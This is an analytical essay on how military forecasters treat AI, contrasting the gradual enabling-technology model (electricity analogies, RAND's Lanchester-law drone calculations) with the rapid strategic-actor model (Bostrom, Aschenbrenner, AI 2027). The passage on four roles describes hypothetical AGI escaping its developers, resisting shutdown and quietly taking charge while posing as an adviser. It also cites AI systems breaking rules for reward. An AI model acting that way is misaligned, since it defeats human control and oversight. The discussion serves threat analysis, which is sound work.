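# AI as enabling technology and AI as autonomous strategic actor in military forecasting

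## Two models of AI in military forecasts

Military forecasters try to estimate what armed forces will be able to do in the coming years and how that will affect the balance of power between states. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of their main subjects, and they reason about it using two models. Many defense analysts use the enabling-technology model, in which AI improves existing weapons, sensors and processes while people and organizations decide how to use it. Many researchers who study the risks of advanced AI use the strategic-actor model, in which AI itself comes to do the research, planning or decision-making that people do now, at a superhuman level. Forecasters who use the enabling-technology model tend to expect change over decades, while those who use the strategic-actor model often expect it within a few years, sometimes after looking at the same AI system.

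### One system, two forecasts

In March 2025, Mitre of the research organization RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). A similar question for military forecasting is what the next ten years would look like if a state gained a model that could do the work of an expert military staff, including drafting orders, working out supply and transport, summarizing intelligence and comparing possible plans for the commander.

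In the enabling-technology model, the first few years go to preparation. Engineers have to connect the AI to classified networks and old logistics databases, lawyers and security officers have to approve it, and a few headquarters try it out. Staffs write the same orders as before, only faster. Larger gains come only after the army changes how it trains officers, how many of them a headquarters needs and who may sign off a plan, and each of those changes takes a job or some authority away from somebody. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how armed forces adopted electricity, describes a precedent. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but needed about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. By year ten, the army in the example plans and supplies itself noticeably better, but it is still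 recognizably the same army, and its rivals have probably bought or built something similar.

In the strategic-actor forecast, a state that has one AI model capable of expert staff work can run as many copies as its computers allow. A model that good at staff work is probably also good at designing weapons, writing software and doing AI research, so the state assigns copies to all of these, including the design of a successor that is better at the same work. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, expects this process to produce a century of advances in military technology in less than a decade and to give whoever leads it a decisive advantage. By year ten, the state's original army is obsolete, and so are its rivals' armies.

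Both forecasters can accept the same test results for the model on the day it arrives. They disagree about everything that comes after.

### What a military forecast estimates

A forecast of this kind contains three estimates. The first is capability, which is what a system can do in a test or an exercise. The second is adoption, which is whether armed forces acquire the system, learn to use it and reorganize around it. The third is the effect on the balance of power, which depends on what everyone else does in the meantime.

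In the past, countries with access to the same technology have differed in how they adopted it, and the effects of adoption have also varied. Horowitz (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph around the middle of the nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and mass its forces quickly. The machine gun helped the attacker when only one side had it, but when both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it contributed to the stalemate of the trenches in the First World War.

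Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how military innovations spread, asks three things of any new technology: how its use might change the character of war, how different armed forces would implement it or fail to, and how fast it would spread. He treats what the technology can do by itself as only a starting point. Writers in the strategic-actor tradition argue at length about capability and write much less about adoption. Some of the difference between the two literatures comes from this choice of what to study.

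### The basic terms

A general-purpose technology, in a definition that Ding and Dafoe take from economics, has great scope for continual improvement, pervasive use, and strong complementarities with other technologies. Pervasiveness means many kinds of use as well as many users. A screw is used in almost every industry, but always for the same job, so it doesn't qualify. Complementarity means that most of the benefit comes only after other things change too. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy, and the large gains came when they rebuilt their plants to give each machine its own motor. Complementary innovations are the new equipment, training, doctrine and organization that a technology needs for such gains. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) applies the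 same idea to AI, which it calls a "technology enabler" for robotics, cyber operations, hypersonic flight and the tracking of objects in space.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions differ on the level required. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to at least match the most competent humans, while Mitre requires "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence" across a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is far more capable than either, and Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Narrow AI works only within a specific domain, such as playing Go.

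An agent is a system that receives a goal and chooses its own steps toward it. Horowitz distinguishes three levels of machine behavior that people conflate in ordinary speech. An automatic device, such as a tripwire mine, simply responds to a stimulus. An automated system works through several steps that somebody programmed in advance. An autonomous system looks for the best way to reach a goal, but people set the goal and the limits within which the system works.

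Some definitions of AGI include autonomy. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lets each contributor define AGI and identifies three features that most of the definitions share: general scope, performance at or above the human level, and "a degree of autonomy". A forecaster who adopts such a definition has already partly settled whether to treat AI as an enabling technology or as an autonomous actor.

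*Campaigning* (1997), a U.S. Marine Corps doctrine manual, distinguishes the tactical, operational and strategic levels of war. It describes a campaign as a set of related operations that serve one strategic or operational objective within a given time and space. Tactics concerns winning battles and engagements. At the operational level, commanders decide when, where and for what purpose to fight, or to refuse a fight, so that the separate actions serve a larger objective. Strategy concerns the use or threat of force to achieve the aims of policy. Success at one level does not guarantee success at another, and the manual gives the example of Vietnam, where a series of American tactical victories did not bring strategic success.

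The levels can overlap. In Somalia, according to the Marine Corps, the actions of a squad or even one person could have strategic effects. The number of levels also varies. The October 2022 edition of the US Army's operations manual has four, according to the Army article *Aligning the Sustainment Warfighter Function with FM 3-0*, but three are enough for most purposes here. A claim that AI "plans better than officers" means little unless the reader knows which level of planning it refers to.

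### Four roles for AI

The two models are the ends of a range in how much people leave to AI. The range includes four roles: tool, adviser, delegated commander and independent actor.

AI used as a tool does a set task. For example, Project Maven, a US program that Horowitz describes, set out to automate the analysis of drone video. People decide where the drone flies and how to act on what the software finds. Horowitz adds that such a system is fairly easy to introduce because it does not disrupt any high-status military jobs.

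An AI adviser proposes plans and leaves the choice to a commander. Horowitz discusses algorithms that would help commanders improve battle plans, including during the battle. The staff model in the opening example also starts as an adviser. How long it remains one depends partly on the people it advises. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders could come to rely too heavily on an AI's judgment, including in a crisis. A commander who approves every recommendation within seconds has in practice delegated the decision.

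The delegated commander is an AI that makes its own decisions within human orders. A small case would be a drone swarm that reassigns its own targets after losing some of its members, and a large one would be a battle-management system that directs aircraft and missiles without waiting for approval. Delegation is older than modern AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a Cold War system for ordering a nuclear counterstrike if the country's leaders were dead, as a precedent for automating launch decisions. It shows that a state can delegate an enormous decision to a simple mechanism. A state can also keep a highly capable AI as an adviser, although forecasts tend to raise an AI's role and ability together.

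An independent actor pursues aims that nobody gave it. No armed force has yet fought one, so the military example has to be hypothetical. Mitre's example is an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes its developers' control, operates across cyberspace and resists attempts to turn it off. The nearest real evidence comes from outside war and is much more modest. Rendall and colleagues cite AI systems that have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward, and the reports that OpenAI and the evaluator METR published in August 2026 on a hacking incident involving AI agents and the company Hugging Face. Breaking a rule to finish an assigned task is very different from conducting a campaign for one's own ends, but it does show that a system's behavior can differ from its orders, as the independent-actor scenario assumes.

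An AI can also be an autonomous strategic actor while appearing to be an enabling technology. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AGI serving one of them as "strategic advisor" and somehow ending up in charge. During the war, an observer would see the AGI as an adviser.

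Forecasts on the enabling-technology model mostly concern tools and advisers, with some limited delegation. The strategic-actor model concerns AI with much more autonomy, but its proponents disagree about whether anyone would remain in command. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) distinguishes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first state or company to build superintelligence controls it and overpowers everyone else, from an "extinction doctrine", in which humanity loses control of the superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's automated scientists work for a government, while the escaped AGI in Mitre's case works for no one. Both count as strategic-actor forecasts because the AI does the thinking that decides the outcome.

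### Where the models come from

The enabling-technology model grew out of the study of military innovation. Scholars such as Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen examined how armies and navies had responded to new technology, and found that technology alone seldom shaped the balance of power and that how organizations used it mattered more. Horowitz applied this approach to AI, which he likened to electricity and the combustion engine. Ding and Dafoe added economists' work on general-purpose technologies.

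The strategic-actor model owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) asked what would follow if machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence. Two of the book's ideas bear directly on war. The first is a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The second is a list of "superpowers", summarized in Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), that includes strategizing, hacking and technology research, the last of which could produce military force. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected early on that Bostrom had assumed without showing that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and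 a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the right comparison was an elephant and a mouse.

The communities behind these models overlap, and the labels "defense analyst" and "AI-risk researcher" describe tendencies rather than separate groups. Allan Dafoe co-wrote the study of electricity while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Horowitz and Mitre were among the editors of the collection on the AGI race, which includes contributions from the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence, and Miles Brundage, who expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Donors to the RAND initiative behind the collection include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on AI risk, though RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings.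 Mitre uses both models in his short testimony, warning of a sudden "wonder weapon" and of AGI as an independent actor, but also observing that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than being first to invent it.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about AI and military power often mix three questions that need separate answers: how soon advanced AI will arrive, what role it will take, and how fast military power will change afterwards.

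Horowitz's 2018 article combined a forecast about which kind of AI would arrive with an argument about how armies absorb technology. It covered only narrow AI, on the ground that narrow applications were the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades. That forecast has held up poorly, since within a few years single models could write software, translate, summarize documents and plan. But the argument about Prussia and the machine gun never depended on AI staying narrow. Anyone who thinks general systems have refuted the enabling-technology model still has to show that armies will absorb them faster than they absorbed radio.

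Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 percent. They also note that estimates of the time until AGI arrives have become much shorter in recent years. In answer to a separate question, more than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technological development would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks. That result is more relevant to military forecasting, but it still concerns the pace of invention. New designs have to go through procurement, production and training before they change what an army can do, and the survey gives no estimate of how long that would take.

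The role a government gives AI is also separate from whether AGI has arrived. A government could have AGI and use it only for advice, or give a much weaker system authority to fire. The third group in Amadori and colleagues' taxonomy, the "replacement doctrine", includes people who expect AI to take over nearly all human work but do not expect any one state to become able to prevail over all the others. Fearon similarly accepts that AGI might give one state massive economic and conventional military advantages, but argues that this state still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

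## How the enabling-technology model leads to gradual change

Forecasters who use the enabling-technology model can accept that AI will improve rapidly in the laboratory and still expect slow change on the battlefield, because in their model an invention is only the first step. Engineers must improve it until it works in the field, other people must supply the equipment, data and skills it depends on, a government must buy it, and an armed force must rewrite its doctrine and retrain its members. The force fights better only after all these steps, so a long delay at any of them holds up the result.

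### From invention to military effectiveness

Horowitz distinguishes new technology from military innovation, which he defines as a significant change in how an armed force organizes and fights. When he wrote *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he judged that no use of AI had yet caused such a change, and that military AI had not even reached the stage of the tank's first appearance in the First World War. By 1940, more than twenty years later, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Horowitz attributes Germany's huge advantage in the Battle of France that year to blitzkrieg, its new way of using them together.

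Invention accounts for little of the delay, because private companies do most of it for AI and have their own reasons to move quickly. Improvement takes longer than laboratory results suggest, because battlefields are hard places for machines to work. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study. The best object-detection models that can run on a small onboard computer perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and every extra sensor adds weight and drains the battery. Data is also scarce, because nobody can record a war before it starts. The self-driving car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars will operate, and it still relies on remote operators to get them out of difficult situations.

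Engineers are making progress on some of these problems. A Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 a drone, and Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. But working drones still need complementary innovation. American factories could not build them in very large numbers without substitutes for Chinese components, and those substitutes do not yet exist. Software also needs usable data, and in 2024 the manager of a US Army program for supplying AI described the Army's data as unlabeled and "spread out all over the place".

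Procurement also delays adoption. The defense analyst Paul Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, called the rivalry between the United States and China in military AI an "adoption competition" and noted that AI makes up only about 1 percent of the US defense budget. According to the US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), American acquisition cannot keep pace with China, which adapts by linking civilian industry to its armed forces, or with Russia, which adapts by revising its methods in combat. If so, much of the delay comes from the buying institution, and a forecaster can't simply assume that one country's adoption lag applies to another.

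Existing careers also influence what a service buys. The US Navy could have developed an armed, stealthy drone from the X-47B, an experimental aircraft that took off from and landed on carriers by itself. It instead funded the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed aircraft. Horowitz treats the failure to fund the X-47B as bureaucratic resistance to a disruptive technology.

Doctrine and training can take longer still. Steckler gives the example of the US Army's fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. The Army began developing a replacement in 2013 and settled on it in June 2025. The example is a little unfair, since an enemy is unlikely to exploit an outdated fitness test, and aircraft carriers are a better one. Horowitz writes that by 2018 the Chinese navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent at them, while the Soviet Union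 had tried for decades and failed.

An armed force can complete all these steps and still be held back by a task it did not improve. Steckler reports that computer vision let users of the targeting system that grew out of Project Maven process 1,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised the number to 5,000. During the first 38 days of the war in Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. On those figures, target processing was no longer the main limit on the campaign. Steckler judges that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success or change the nature of how America fights.

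The length of these delays can change. Steckler sorts them into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing, integration and oversight. He expects a total war against an equal opponent to reduce most of them, because political leaders would pay for more research, shorten reviews and overrule reluctant officers. But they could not quickly supply missing factories and components, and connecting thousands of new systems would remain difficult. The United States might therefore adopt AI fastest after a war had begun, when it could be too late.

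### Why Horowitz compares AI to an engine

A missile or a submarine has a fairly limited set of uses, so an analyst can begin to estimate its effects from its range, speed and destructive power. A combustion engine must first go into something else, such as a truck, a tank or an aircraft. Horowitz puts AI in the same category as the engine because it can steer vehicles, interpret images and help to coordinate a battle. His example is the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. An autonomous Reaper would look the same from the outside, but software would fly it.

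How much a country gains from being first depends on how easily others can follow. Horowitz applies what he calls adoption capacity theory, which holds that an innovation's spread depends on how much money and organizational change it requires. In one future he describes, the military uses of AI stay close to commercial products, so companies in many countries copy each other's advances, armed forces buy the results, and the leader's advantage soon shrinks. In the other, the most valuable uses have no civilian counterpart, so rivals would have to steal or reinvent them, and the first country to adopt them could stay ahead for longer. Software that manages a battle at machine speed might be one such use.

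Training an advanced model takes expensive hardware, which favors rich countries, but running the finished model takes much less. Maven's recent improvement came from a commercial language model, which fits the first future better than the second. This evidence is inconclusive, because a rival with an equally good model would still have to connect it to its own sensors, weapons and headquarters.

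The leading power also has more to lose from a disruptive change. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and at first wanted carriers mainly for aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield. In Horowitz's account, a change in the balance of power is most likely when an innovation requires a large reorganization, because only some states will manage it.

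Horowitz limited the article to narrow AI partly because experts disagreed widely about when more general AI would arrive. He briefly considered AGI, writing that it would be a separate prize only if the first state to develop it could lock in economic or military leadership before others caught up. He thought such a large lead was unlikely but gave little argument for this, which matters because forecasters who use the strategic-actor model expect that kind of lead.

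Horowitz's later statements apply the same framework to more capable AI. He worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. In a 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he again called AI a general-purpose technology. He said that it could be in every military system within a decade, including nuclear ones, and that people too rarely ask where, how and for what each kind of AI should be used. He also wants them to compare an AI with whatever did the job before, since tired people watching for missile launches make mistakes too.

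Training remains central to his argument. He described research with Lauren Kahn in which people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and people who knew more judged its accuracy better. An army that gives its soldiers AI after a short course may therefore use it worse than one that waits, which is another reason to expect a slow start.

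Horowitz also discussed a much larger role for AI in the same interview. He contrasted an autonomous aircraft that flies missions under human supervision with a commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific who hands control of a major war to an algorithm. He presented the second as the case people worry about, because the algorithm would replace human judgment and speed up the conflict. Even in that case, the AI has control because a commander delegated it.

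### The case of electricity

Ding and Dafoe test the comparison with electricity against the historical record. In the 2023 version of their study, they propose that a general-purpose technology affects military power through many separate applications, that its largest effects come late, and that some of the most important reach the armed forces indirectly, through a more productive civilian economy. They also predict that countries will gain most if their armed forces can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology.

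Electricity changed warfare gradually, as armed forces adopted searchlights, telephones, radio and electric gun controls. The combined effect was large. The dreadnought, the battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, relied on electrical communications and range finders to direct its heavy guns at long distances. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s had instead predicted electric rays of destruction and engines that would deliver shocks across the battlefield, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. Ding and Dafoe think today's forecasters are making a similar mistake when they concentrate on autonomous weapons, and they expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support.

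The main inventions behind electric power came early, with the dynamo in 1866 and the transformer in 1886. Ding and Dafoe trace how long some of the military applications took:

| Application | First military use | First use in war | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900, British fleet | 1904–05, Russo-Japanese War | 1914, British navy |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938, German air force |
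| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s, British navy | First World War | 1914, half the British battle fleet |
| Electrically powered miniguns | 1950s, United States | 1960s, Vietnam War | 1960s, United States |

Shortages of skilled people explain part of the delay. In the years before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while civilian employers paid about $100 for similar skills. The Army also built its coastal defenses around direct current while civilian industry was moving to alternating current, and eventually had to switch to the civilian standard because separate power systems cost too much to maintain.

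Electricity added to American air power directly, through equipment aboard the aircraft, and indirectly, through factories. American manufacturing did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, about four decades after the early advances. Electric motors on individual machines then made mass production easier, and in the Second World War the United States built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

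To test their prediction about civilian industry, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. Russia's armed forces tried hard to electrify, training scientists, subsidizing companies and developing advanced electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on imported parts, which the war cut off. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could learn its marching orders from poorly protected messages. Russia lost heavily, and the Germans captured about 100,000 men.

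Russia was poorer and less industrial than Britain, which might by itself explain most of its trouble with electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore also compare the two countries' use of submarines, a new technology from the same period with far fewer uses. Here Russia came closer to keeping up. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, and in the Baltic its Bars-class boats sank eight ships in 1916–17, while British submarines there sank 15 merchant ships in total. This suggests that Russia could master a single weapon with a small group of specialists but could not spread electrical skill through its whole military. However, a comparison of two countries and two technologies can't rule out every other explanation, and Russia also depended on Germany for its submarine engines.

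The evidence for an unusually long delay is weaker than the evidence for the prediction about civilian industry. The first modern submarine entered US service in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. The British navy first equipped its fleet with radio in 1900 and used it widely by 1914, almost the same interval. Radio looks slower only if one counts from Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888. The minigun is also weak evidence of slow adoption, because the US military bought 10,000 of them within about a decade of their development. Electricity did take many decades to reach every branch of the armed forces, but this was partly because people kept inventing new uses for it.

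These results matter for Horowitz's first future, in which commercial AI spreads quickly and narrows the gap between strong and weak armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one dynamo did not electrify an army. Similarly, a country can obtain a model quickly but lack the engineers to adapt it to hundreds of military jobs. If the strongest armed forces also have the strongest AI industries behind them, AI could reinforce their lead. Ding later extended the argument from armies to whole countries in a 2024 book. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, summarizes the book as arguing that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies across many sectors, rather than by dominating a few leading industries.

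Ding and Dafoe count from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and conclude that, if AI follows electricity's timeline, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That date depends heavily on which interval is used. It assumes about forty years, which is roughly the lag for American factories. Ding and Dafoe place the end of military electrification in the Second World War, more than seventy years after the dynamo, and the same interval for AI would run into the 2080s. They also cite evidence that productivity gains have come sooner with each new general-purpose technology, which would bring the date forward. The 2050s date is best read as an illustration of how long such a process can take.

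### RAND's four competitions and Lanchester's square law

A more recent use of the model assumes much more powerful AI. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a university notice, describes a report by seven researchers that RAND published in January 2026. The competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the researchers asked how war would change if human brainpower were no longer a bottleneck. They still concluded that much depends on how armed forces reorganize.

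For quantity against quality, they used an equation from the First World War named after the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. Suppose that two forces shoot at each other, everyone can see and hit everyone else, and neither side gets reinforcements. Each side then loses fighters at a rate equal to the number of enemies still shooting multiplied by how effective each of them is. From this it follows that

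fighting strength = effectiveness × (number of fighters)²

and that the difference between the two sides' strengths stays constant until one side has nobody left. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

Suppose two forces of 1,000 fight, and one has weapons that are 30 percent more effective. Its strength is 1.3 × 1,000², or 1.3 million, against 1 million for the other side. If they fight until one side is destroyed, the better-armed force has a strength of 300,000 left. Dividing by 1.3 and taking the square root gives about 480 survivors. A moderate improvement in weapons turns an even fight into a clear victory. But the other side could have canceled this advantage by bringing about 1,140 fighters instead of 1,000, because the square root of 1.3 is about 1.14.

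AI might help each soldier find targets sooner or each missile hit more often, so the analyst raises the coefficient in this calculation from 1.0 to 1.3. The analyst keeps everything else the same, including the decision to fight this battle with 1,000 people on each side, though a better commander might well have decided differently.

RAND has long used such equations. *Simplified Model of a Symmetric Tactical Air War* (Giamboni, Mengel and Dishington, 1951) adapted them to air forces and then added ground forces. The 2026 report applies the square law to autonomous aircraft. In the case as ScienceBlog describes it, 300 autonomous fighters face 950 cheaper drones, and each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. They lose 646 aircraft to destroy 300, a ratio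 of little more than two to one, because the losses would reflect the full nine-to-one advantage only if the two sides had equal numbers.

The researchers took the nine-to-one figure from the Second World War, when Germany's Me 262 jet had about that advantage in quality over the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller-driven fighter. Since the square root of nine is three, more than three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to win. The researchers suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest quality advantage any side can get against a sophisticated opponent. The result depends on that limit, because with 300 fighters against 950 drones, an advantage only slightly above ten to one would reverse it. A forecaster who expects AI to design radically better weapons has no reason to accept a limit based on Second World War aircraft.

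AI makes the biggest difference to cost. The report estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. The robotic fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. At equal spending, the side with robots gets 4.7 times as many aircraft, so each crewed jet would have to be about 22 times as effective as a robotic one for the sides to be evenly matched. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that AI could bring quantity back into air and naval warfare, and he later coined the term "precise mass" for cheap drones with the accuracy of much more expensive missiles.

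The square law is a strong assumption. If terrain, range or poor coordination forced the drones to fight one at a time, strength would grow in proportion to numbers instead of their square, and the 300 fighters would destroy all 950 drones while losing about 106 of their own. The law also doesn't fit one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves whether or not they hit. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, has warned that combat models rest on very little empirical knowledge of real combat. The calculation shows that numbers can defeat quality under certain conditions, which a real air war may not meet.

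The RAND researchers expect AI to help both sides in the competition between hiding and finding. Better software can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals into one picture. The hider can respond with what they call "fog of war machines", which coordinate decoys and false radio traffic, and schedule troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. Edward Geist, one of the seven researchers, had already argued for using AI in deception in *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019).

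The researchers think the hider can keep up partly because combining information from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They add that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it does not have. The second point is stronger, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and exact answers, and a commander looking for tanks may need only a good guess about where most of them are.

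The RAND researchers also expect limited information to keep command close to present practice, in which senior commanders set the objectives and local units choose how to reach them. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not, and AI could make both better at using what they know. The researchers therefore don't expect AI to produce a single headquarters that directs everything, or swarms that decide for themselves. Their conclusion would weaken if cheap, secure communications let everyone share nearly all their information, but an enemy would try hard to prevent that.

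In cyber warfare, an attacker needs to find only one weakness in millions of lines of code, while a defender has to protect every line. AI could reduce the attacker's advantage by helping programmers remove weaknesses before anyone installs the software. But attackers can also target the defender's AI, and an adversary who gained control of a system that monitors a whole network could do enormous damage.

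Burdette reports the overall conclusion that the US military should look for ways to use AI in mass, deception, decentralized command and resilience to cyberattack. Most of this would require people to make difficult choices. Officers would have to accept losing many drones, resist adding expensive features to each one, and take deception more seriously than they have.

### The assumption that people do the adapting

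In the historical cases, people had to design electric motors, rewire factories and write manuals for radio operators, and the time this took accounts for much of the adoption lag. The enabling-technology model assumes that people will also do the work of adapting to AI. Horowitz expects officers to revise training and promotion, Ding and Dafoe expect engineers to adapt general models to particular military jobs, and the RAND researchers expect the advantage to go to the side that reorganizes best.

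The difficulty is clearest in the RAND report. If brainpower is no longer scarce, AI could presumably help design the new force, test its tactics in simulation and write its training courses. In the researchers' defense, reorganizing an armed force takes authority as well as intelligence, and an admiral won't give up ships just because a plan is excellent. But this explains only part of the lag. Of the obstacles Steckler describes, AI seems much better suited to labeling data and connecting incompatible software than to overcoming an officer's attachment to a career or building a factory.

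Some writers who use the model acknowledge that AI might not fit the analogy. RAND's *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (2025) compares AI to the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet, but then says it might become "an actor in warfighting". Ding and Dafoe note that some AI systems differ from electricity in their autonomy, and warn that the historical lessons may not fully transfer. They do not adjust their estimate of the 2050s to account for this. To do so, they would have to estimate how much of the lag consists of work that AI could take over, and the history of electricity provides no evidence on that.

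## How the strategic-actor model leads to rapid change

Forecasters who use the strategic-actor model expect AI to take over most of the adapting that people had to do for electricity. They also expect AI to improve itself before it turns to weapons, so that by then it is far more capable than the engineers and officers around it. Much of the speed in these forecasts comes from this self-improvement, which happens before any armed force has changed.

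### From automated research to new weapons

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then do the same. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a month-by-month scenario about two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

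In the scenario, AI first helps human researchers. In early 2026, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50 percent faster than it would without AI assistants. By the spring of 2027, it can run about 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. A human research team grows slowly because every new member needs years of education, but each new copy of Agent-3 starts with everything the original learned, so the main limit on adding copies is the number of computers.

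By September a single copy of the next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, which gives it as much thinking time as 15 million people. But because the copies must share limited computing power for their experiments, research goes only about 50 times faster than it would with people alone, or about a year of progress every week. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, and by the middle of 2028 Agent-5 is far ahead of the best people in every field.

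Weapons are the last thing to change. Agent-5 designs them and runs the factories, in special zones where the government has waived most regulations. It directs the construction workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, and in 2029 both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, as well as new missiles and interceptors to stop those missiles.

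Bostrom had explained in *Superintelligence* why such speed might put one side permanently ahead. He compared the length of the "takeoff", the time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, with the gap between the leading project and the next one. He found that gaps of a few months to a few years were typical in past races for strategically important technologies. A follower two years behind goes through a decades-long takeoff alongside the leader, but if the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader finishes before the follower begins and might then have a decisive strategic advantage.

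In the scenario, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent in August 2027, and its research is going 25 times faster than people alone could manage, so its lead is worth about fifty months of ordinary research. The Soviet Union took about that long to follow the United States with an atomic bomb, and the American monopoly in those years did not lead to world domination. A forecaster who expects a lead of months to be decisive must therefore assume either an even faster takeoff or a technology that matters more than the bomb did.

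### Workforce, planner and independent actor

Three separate claims about AI can support a forecast of rapid military change, and many writers make them together. AI might be a research workforce that invents better weapons, a superhuman planner that could win campaigns even with the weapons both sides already have, or an independent actor with aims of its own. Any of these could be true without the others. Automated engineers could give an army far better missiles while its generals went on planning as before, and a brilliant planner might invent nothing. An AI with aims of its own could do great damage without being superhuman at research or planning, if people had already given it control of enough weapons. Evidence for one claim is also fairly weak evidence for the others. If an AI proves a difficult theorem, for example, that is some evidence of its research ability but not much evidence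 that it could run a campaign.

Aschenbrenner's forecast in Situational Awareness rests almost entirely on the research workforce. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, working on military technology day and night. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much the resulting lead would matter. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the US-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, stealth and reconnaissance.

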